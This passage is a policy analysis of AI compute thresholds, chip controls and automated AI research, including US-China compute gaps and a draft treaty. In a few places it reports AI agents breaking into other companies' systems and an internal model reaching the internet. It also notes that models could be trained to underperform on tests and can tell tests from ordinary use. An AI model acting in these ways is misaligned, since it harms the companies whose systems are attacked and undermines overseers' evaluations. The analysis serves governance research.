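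Forecasters also disagree about what full automation would do. IFP thinks it might only keep capabilities growing at the present rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, concluded that the existing evidence was not enough to forecast how automated research will develop, and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR has since obtained some of the company data that CSET wanted, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about what such data meant. METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

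## What control of chips still limits once research is automated

AI systems will need chips to automate AI research. Most of this work will be inference and modest experiments that fall below training-run thresholds, but the supply of chips limits all of it. Control over chips may therefore matter more as those thresholds become less useful, at least until someone with few chips obtains a model that can already do the research.

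### Ten times the chips

The number of AI researchers that a developer can run is a simple division:

AI researchers = compute set aside for running them ÷ compute that each copy uses

In the past, a laboratory that was short of chips could still hire more people. Once AI does the research, a shortage of chips limits how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, as well as how many experiments.

Suppose two developers have equally good models and methods, but one has a million H100s and the other has 100,000. Each uses 20 percent of its chips to run AI researchers, 40 percent for experiments, 20 percent to train its next big model and 20 percent to serve customers. Assume an AI researcher uses one H100 on average and the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. One chip per researcher is a guess, but a different number would change both columns by the same factor.

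| | Developer with 1,000,000 chips | Developer with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Experiments of 10^24 FLOP | About 14 a day | About 10 a week |
| Time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP | 14.5 days | 145 days |

The smaller developer can't fix this by reallocating its chips. If it put every chip into the big training run, the run would still take 29 days, and no automated researchers could work in the meantime. If it stopped serving customers, it would have a quarter more chips for everything else but no income.

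A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would do slower research, though not ten times slower, because a larger group of researchers duplicates more work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule ten times the chips would make research about 3.2 times as fast. If the two developers started level, the smaller one would make less progress in the first year than the larger one made in four months, and would end the year about eight months behind.

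The rule is rough, but it doesn't depend much on whether researchers can replace chips, because the smaller developer has fewer of both. It also leaves out a reason for the gap to widen. If the larger developer's progress lets its models run on a third of the compute, it can run 600,000 AI researchers on the same chips, and the ratio becomes 30 to 1.

The speed of research depends on how many chips one developer can use, not on how many its country has. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1, but American developers compete with each other and divide their share. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only has to collect enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. In the extreme case, if five American developers each had a fifth of their country's compute and one Chinese developer had all of China's, each American developer would have only 1.8 times as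 much as the Chinese one and, by the square-root rule, would do research about a third faster. China is unlikely to pool all its chips, since they are of many kinds and are already used for other work. CSIS also expects pooling to stop working once a single frontier model takes millions of chips.

### The compute behind past innovations

How much a small chip stock holds back research depends on how much compute it takes to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure this. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those that came from earlier models in the same series. For each one, Barnett went back to the original research, added up the operations in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware, where the researchers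 had reported it. Seven of the 36 give an idea of the range:

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP in experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9×10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Relates each word to the words before it | 4×10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides the data that training keeps in memory among many chips | Almost none | 50 |
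| FlashAttention | 2022 | Does the Transformer's main calculation with less memory traffic | 6×10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | Balances model size and training text | 1.1×10^23 | Not known |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only part of the model for each word | 1.2×10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains the model to predict several words at once | 3.9×10^23 | Not known |

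Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of chips for a short time. Developing one method from 2021 took hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under each of two caps on compute. One limited total operations to the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The other limited the hardware to eight H100s. Both caps are far below anything governments have proposed, and each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

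Sorting the innovations by date makes the result look less discouraging for compute controls. Excluding those that took almost no compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 2×10^21 FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 took, so that cap would have blocked them all. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at these levels might slow progress. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so some of this growth may not reflect what the innovations needed.

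The evidence for the hardware finding is weaker. Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, none of them from 2024. Nine of the 23 exceed the cap of eight H100s, but seven of those are ways to spread a large training run over many chips, which a developer with eight chips would have no use for.

Barnett's method also can't measure the total compute the research took, because it counts only published experiments. That leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work that researchers built on, and later tests at a larger scale. It also omits methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret, and everything after pre-training, where many of the recent gains came from. On the other hand, the count could overstate how much compute the research needed, since researchers with few chips would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

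The count also treats all innovations as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016, so no plausible cap would have stopped them. Discovering the Chinchilla rule took more than 2,000 times as much compute because it required measuring what happens as models grow. A small developer would have had trouble doing that.

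Most importantly, people did the research on Barnett's list. A cap of eight H100s would have limited their experiments but not how many of them could work. If AI does the research, the same cap would leave room for about eight researchers under the assumption in the example above. The AI model might not even fit, because eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory and the largest open models need about 1,000 gigabytes unless compressed. Barnett's result therefore probably understates how much a very tight limit on chips would slow automated research. It is still good evidence that limits loose enough to be realistic would leave most kinds of research possible.

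### A trained model needs few chips

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they later decided they had to. The paper examines a plan that starts with a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce it, governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade.

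A ban on large training runs could work as long as nobody has trained a model that is too dangerous to use freely. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a few chips can run it. The paper's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can do enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor. Such a model could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone, so the ban would not stop it.

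Holding 1,000 gigabytes of model weights in memory takes about 13 H100s, which would cost about $350,000 at $27,000 each. At the same price, the 29,000 chips that could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would cost nearly $800 million. Copying the weights over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours.

A developer could not easily prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because developers keep many copies on many chips during training and save earlier versions. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He rates both the creation and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, though the number of chips elsewhere is growing.

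Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse, because smaller clusters can train more capable models each year. Developers may also learn to split one training run among many small clusters, each within the legal limit. Barnett doesn't claim to know when any of this would make control impossible, and suspects that governments would recognise the point only after passing it. That is a reason to act early, but it also means nobody can check the warning against evidence yet.

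Someone with a small cluster would still do research much more slowly than a large developer. If each AI researcher needs one chip, as assumed earlier, someone with 13 chips and a stolen model could run 13 AI researchers, while the developer that trained the model could run 200,000. If the square-root rule holds over such a wide range, research even with 1,000 chips would be about 32 times slower than with a million, so a group with 1,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to match a month's progress at the large developer.

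This is reassuring only if the danger lies in winning a race, since 13 chips could run a model good enough to break into computer systems. The slower group could also build on what the leading developers publish instead of discovering everything itself. Barnett's argument therefore seems right about access to dangerous capabilities but much weaker about the speed of further research.

### How far behind the chip-poor developers are

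Chinese companies offer the best available test of whether having few chips holds a developer back, since they have skilled researchers and can read everything their American rivals publish. The gap in compute is close to the ten-to-one ratio in the example. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

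In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" and that American models had a clear lead on most kinds of test. In November, Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, put the American lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

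The gap is sometimes smaller. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that ranked third on a leading capability index at its launch, behind two American systems (Cain 2026, *China has subverted the AI race*). But Moonshot may not be a good example of what a developer can do without chips. The model drew attention to the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were legally renting in other countries, and a US agency began to map the practice (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

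Chinese developers complain of falling behind. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, said the gap with American AI may be "widening". Chan reported that start-ups were especially short of compute, partly because of export controls and partly because they had less money. By November, Chinese developers faced the new American rule on rented chips and a campaign by American companies to stop them training on American models' answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods the companies had long relied on.

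A gap of a few months also matters more than it used to. Eight months of progress is a 4.6-fold gain if algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, and nearly a 10-fold gain if it improves 30-fold a year. A Chinese developer could therefore stay eight months behind while the efficiency gap between its models and the best American ones doubled.

### Why the gap is not larger

Under the square-root rule, the gap should be larger than six to nine months. If two developers had started level and one had done research 1.9 times as fast as the other for three years, the slower one would now be about 17 months behind. This is only a rough check, because the ratio surely varied and AI did little of the research at first. Still, the Chinese developers have probably had a good deal of outside help.

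China had more chips than the official figures show. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China, which means smuggling would have increased the country's supply by roughly half. China also had access to rented chips.

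Methods also spread. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in either country quickly reach the other through publication or theft, and finds no strong evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones.

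Developers that copy a leader's ideas still need chips. They have to find out which version of an idea works and then carry out a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results. American developers can also copy Chinese methods, and Chinese companies publish more of their methods than American companies do.

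Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in September 2026, although analysts thought distillation was not the only reason for the companies' progress. Anthropic had already accused three companies of this. One of them, MiniMax, may have collected about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude. One experiment in copying DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models used only about 4 billion.

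In that experiment, the smaller models lost more ability. On a test of PhD-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy nearly as large scored 62 percent, and one about a twenty-fifth of the size scored 34 percent. Epoch AI guesses that a developer can get most of a frontier model's abilities this way with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully catch up, though it admits the evidence is limited.

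Epoch AI expected the gap to stay about the same or grow over the next two or three years, and named automated research as the main uncertainty. Developers with more chips can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, so the capability gap could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic suggests this may have begun, but nobody has published a similar measurement for a Chinese developer.

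Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute is decisive, but concedes that China could erase most of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, or by training on American models' answers. American developers are not on course to be secure against a foreign state. If China caught up this way, a limit on chips would still leave it with fewer automated researchers, but they would be as good as the American ones.

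### Speed, scale and access

Limits on chips affect the scale of use most, because the effect there is proportional. A country with nine times the chips can run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model, whether they write software, look for security flaws or do research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument early, while predicting that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. The prediction was premature, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If four American developers each matched it, the figure would be 14.

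Control of chips limits what a country can run itself, but not how widely others use its models. When the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the leading American models refused to help, so its security team downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on machines it controlled. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud services help Chinese models spread.

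Limits on chips also slow research, but less than proportionally. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. By the square-root rule, this would increase the American advantage in research speed by only about 40 percent. The effect could fade by 2030, when the ratio under strict enforcement would be 17 if China's chip production grew slowly but only 5 if it grew quickly.

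Even a modest advantage in speed gives the leader some choice about how to use it. An American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match the rival's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack therefore argues that the United States could slow its frontier research without falling behind, as long as it kept its chip advantage and stopped others from stealing its methods.

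Access to a capability is the first thing that control of chips fails to limit. The compute needed for any fixed capability eventually falls until a small stock of chips is enough, and a leaked model has the same effect immediately. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from everyone else has to act before the first developer finishes training a model that has it, or keep the weights from leaking.

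## Ways of keeping a threshold up to date

In the 1990s, keeping the supercomputer limit up to date meant raising it so that it would not cover machines anyone could buy. An AI training threshold needs correcting in both directions, because growing budgets push ordinary models over it while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below. None of the fixes that researchers and legislators have proposed handles both problems well.

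### Revising the number

The simplest way to keep a threshold up to date is to let officials change the number. The European Commission has this power, and the AI Act requires it to take algorithmic improvements into account. President Biden's 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given such a power to a new state office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

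California then moved away from the idea. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of the developers it covered, but legislators removed this power in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions need updating, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The department's yearly recommendations begin on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Only the legislature can act on them, so a recommendation made that January might not take effect until the start of 2028.

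The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling between revisions of a threshold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold left unchanged for t years will be r^t times too high for the capability it was meant to cover.

| Delay | Gains of 3-fold a year | Gains of 10-fold a year | Gains of 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times too high | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
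| 60 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |
| One year | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |

Congress imposed two waiting periods, six months and 60 days, on changes to the supercomputer limits. These did little harm, because at the growth rate forecast in 1995 the uncontrollable level rose only 16 percent in six months. A six-month wait could leave an AI threshold several times too high.

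Negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. After three years of 3-fold annual gains, the same capabilities take about 1/27 as much compute. To keep covering them, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7×10^23 FLOP, which roughly 100 H100s could reach in a hundred days. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could not supervise that many, and the governments that have lobbied the Commission want a higher threshold. If the Commission revises the threshold, it will therefore probably raise it, as happened in the 1990s.

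Congress could speed up revision by letting an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. It could also set a review date, since a survey of American agencies found them more likely to review a rule when the law sets a clear interval for doing so.

The fastest procedure is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban large training runs worldwide, and the head of its technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

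Being able to change a threshold quickly doesn't help officials choose the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts should meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would catch efficient models and base changes on measurements instead of lobbying. However, the panel would always be late, because it could act only after somebody had trained the efficient model, disclosed how much compute it took and let others test it.

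A regulator can allow for the delay by setting the threshold lower than it needs to be today. If reviews are yearly and efficiency improves 10-fold between them, the threshold would have to start at a tenth of the level that causes concern, and it would cover many harmless models for most of the year.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

A law can avoid revisions by defining its threshold relative to something that changes, such as the largest training run so far. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run.

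Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run solves the problem of a growing number of covered models. Besides their forecasts for fixed thresholds, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which is stable enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

For a fixed capability, a relative threshold becomes outdated faster than a fixed one. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is set at a tenth of that, and a dangerous capability needs exactly 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grows 4-fold in a year and efficiency improves 10-fold, the threshold rises to 4×10^26 FLOP while the capability needs only 10^25. The threshold is then 40 times too high, whereas a fixed one would be 10 times too high. Like the limits of the 1990s, a relative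 threshold rises to exempt ordinary systems and stops covering whatever falls below it.

A relative threshold also depends on the size of rivals' training runs, which a company may not know because developers often keep it secret. One unusually large run would immediately exempt every other developer's models. No government has adopted a relative threshold.

The other option is to adjust for efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The adjusted unit is effective compute:

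effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain since a base year

A law could set its threshold at, say, 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, which would automatically lower the limit on physical compute to cover more efficient models.

Researchers disagree on how to measure the gain. If gains have been 3-fold a year since the end of 2023, the threshold would now be 3.7×10^23 ordinary FLOP. If they have been 10-fold a year, it would be 10^22, which three H100s could reach in a hundred days. Serious research supports both rates, and the choice between them determines whether the law would cover only companies with a hundred chips or also students with three.

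A single index would also be inaccurate for individual developers, since a company with secret methods gets more than the average from each operation, and a beginner gets less. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that an efficiency adjustment would not account for changes in risk, such as new defences that make an old capability less dangerous. For now, effective compute is better suited to informing revisions of a threshold than to defining a legal duty.

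Counting more of the compute that a developer already uses is a less ambitious fix. Caputo (2025) warns that progress is moving away from pre-training, which weakens rules that assume progress will keep coming from it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the teacher models used for distillation, and argues against rules that let developers omit large parts of their work, such as abandoned branches of a training run. Counting the teacher would close the loophole that makes a distilled model appear to need little compute. But the paper would exclude open resources, so a developer who learns from freely published models may still have little to count, and no counting rule helps when a developer has found a better algorithm.

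### Capability tests after the threshold

A threshold can be lower than necessary if, as Heim and Koessler propose, it only decides which models need testing. A low threshold also lasts longer. If it starts at a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs, the compute needed falls to the threshold after 4.2 years with efficiency improving 3-fold a year, 2 years at 10-fold and 16 months at 30-fold. Officials still have to lower the threshold eventually, but they have time to notice the need. Meanwhile, testing clears the growing number of harmless models above the threshold.

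However, this arrangement depends on reliable tests. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, evaluators have no standard method, so two of them can reach different conclusions about the same model. Outsiders also need more access to check a test than to check a FLOP count, and a developer could train a model to score badly on purpose.

Tests can show that a model has a capability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one. A user may get more out of the model later with better prompts or extra training. The most advanced models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

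The EU has adopted part of this approach by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. This helps with efficient models only if somebody brings them to the Commission's attention, because the Commission cannot test everything small developers release, and those developers have no reason to volunteer.

Relying on tests without any threshold can leave developers unsure which models will be restricted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models using criteria it had not specified. A threshold in FLOP is crude, but a developer knows before training whether it applies.

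### Regulating the company instead of the model

Thresholds on single training runs miss most automated research. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research.

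Under this approach, a large developer could not escape its duties by distilling a big model into a small one, replacing training with heavy inference, or splitting its work into many modest runs. The duties could also cover models that the developer uses only internally. This is a considerable advantage in regulating automated research, which happens inside companies before the public sees any result.

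However, a company test does not keep covering a capability as it spreads to companies that spend less. If efficiency improves 10-fold in a year, the compute for a result that costs $1 billion this year will cost about $100 million next year. A company far below the spending threshold could then match the result that had put its rival above it. Like a relative threshold, a company test exempts ordinary systems but also misses efficient ones.

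Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a worse sign of danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything, and it would still count as a small company under a revenue test.

California and New York have adopted revenue tests, but only for developers that have already passed the compute threshold. This gives up the main advantage of regulating companies, since a rich company whose best model took 9×10^25 operations has no duties under either law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also covered models below the compute threshold. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the changes made to satisfy opponents included excluding those models and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

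CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with the EU's rules and other frameworks and finds that they largely agree on what developers should do but differ on what to govern. A federal law could therefore reasonably keep the duties and change the test for which developers they apply to. It could cover a developer if either its spending or one of its models passed a threshold, instead of requiring both.

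### Automated research as the trigger

A law could also attach duties to the automation of AI research itself, which makes the other thresholds go out of date. The first step is to measure it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of this automation and its effects, including how a company divides its compute, what share of its research budget goes to compute, and which actions its AI systems may take without human approval.

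The most useful metric for compute thresholds is the yearly gain in compute efficiency. A company would measure how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score this year and compare that with last year's figure. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible, though an accurate estimate may require training models that the company has no other use for. They warn that the figure doesn't show why efficiency improved. It measures catch-up progress rather than frontier progress, but catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a threshold.

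With these figures, a regulator could review its threshold after a set gain in efficiency instead of on a set date. If it did so every time efficiency tripled, reviews would come once a year if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, about every six months at 10-fold and about every four months at 30-fold. Companies might hesitate to reveal their standing, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an industry-wide average would be less sensitive. But an average would hide a company that was pulling ahead, which is the one a regulator most needs to know about. Their list of promising metrics for confidential reports to governments also omits efficiency, which seems worth adding.

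The next step is to decide what should happen when a metric gets too high. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, turns this vague word into a conditional rule. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these lines, the government would encourage it to move researchers and chips to safety work, defences or spreading existing AI more widely.

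Their sample lines have nothing to do with FLOP:

- Models improve by more than a set amount in a given time.
- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- An AI system helps someone design a biological weapon that they could make with cheap, commercially available equipment.
- Misaligned AI systems cause more than a set amount of harm.

Fist and colleagues offer these as illustrations and want the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the actual thresholds. Such a threshold does not go out of date when algorithms improve. It would exempt ordinary systems of any size and cover an efficient but dangerous one if the company noticed what it could do. Most of the examples are events, though, so the threshold might cover a dangerous system only after it existed. Only the speed of improvement could give much warning.

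It would also be hard to tell when a company had crossed such a line, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early warning threshold shows. If crossing it had burdensome consequences, a company would have a strong reason to interpret its data in its own favor, and a foreign government would have no duty to report anything.

Current law requires companies to disclose little of the necessary information. Fist and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which a model it was using internally reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems.

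Two federal bills would require more. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to using automated research as a trigger for reporting. It would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues support both kinds of reporting, but they would leave measures of research speed and efficiency to voluntary publication. Regulators would then get the weakest information from the companies with the most reason to withhold these measures.

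### Limiting the research itself

The fixes so far assume that the required level of compute will keep falling. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues aims to stop this decline by restricting the research that causes it.

One proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low by today's standards, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They are set low partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms, so the threshold drops before more efficient models appear.

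Countries would also have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. This would help enforce the compute limit, because 16 hidden H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Better algorithms would soon make the 16-chip cluster limit too high. The authors assume 3-fold gains a year, so to offer the same protection the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors think may be impossible and is certainly undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps with little warning. The authors cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

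The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research: methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chip designs, and better ways of making the chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. Officials would decide which of the restricted research to ban and which only to monitor, and countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

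#### Could anyone check?

The treaty relies on the fact that few people can do this research. The proposal estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways of checking compliance. The cleverest relies on the fact that a secret group with a few chips needs a large cluster to make full use of its discoveries. If inspectors review the code for every run on the large monitored clusters, an unfamiliar method is evidence of banned research. This doesn't help if the group has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Small experiments, like many of those on Barnett's list, are even harder to find, and Scher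 knows of no way to detect every cluster of fewer than eight H100s in the world.

But a ban could be useful without stopping all research. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. If the speed of research varies with the square root of effort, as in the earlier comparison of developers, 3-fold yearly gains would slow to about 40 percent a year at a tenth of the effort and 12 percent at a hundredth. A threshold would then take 7 to 21 years to become ten times too high, instead of two. Both the guess and the rule are rough, but they suggest that even a ban some people break would do far more to keep a threshold up to date than revising it more often.

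#### What it would cost

This approach has serious drawbacks, many of them acknowledged in the paper. The United States would give up its lead in AI, everyone would forgo the benefits of better models, and inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The paper replies that the present course is a greater danger to freedom, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. That is a reason to compare the two risks, but it doesn't make the powers safe. The argument will also persuade only people who think superintelligence is near and would probably be catastrophic. For someone mainly worried about cyberattacks, a worldwide ban on a branch of computer science is out of proportion.

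Precedents for restricting knowledge are mixed. The paper cites secrecy rules for nuclear weapons and American export controls on encryption, but the encryption controls helped foreign competitors. The paper acknowledges that precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work, and that there was no political will for the treaty in 2025.

The draft's most serious weakness may be its timing. It concentrates on training, on the grounds that existing models in August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance AI research through inference. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was already leading part of the company's research. The draft does say that once models can advance research in this way, governments must control inference as well as training.

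That would undo some of the most practical ways of checking. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered it promising to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips, so that a data centre could answer users' requests but not take part in a large training run. The same data centre could still run thousands of automated AI researchers. Inspectors would have to examine the models' output, and Scher thinks this would give high confidence only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.
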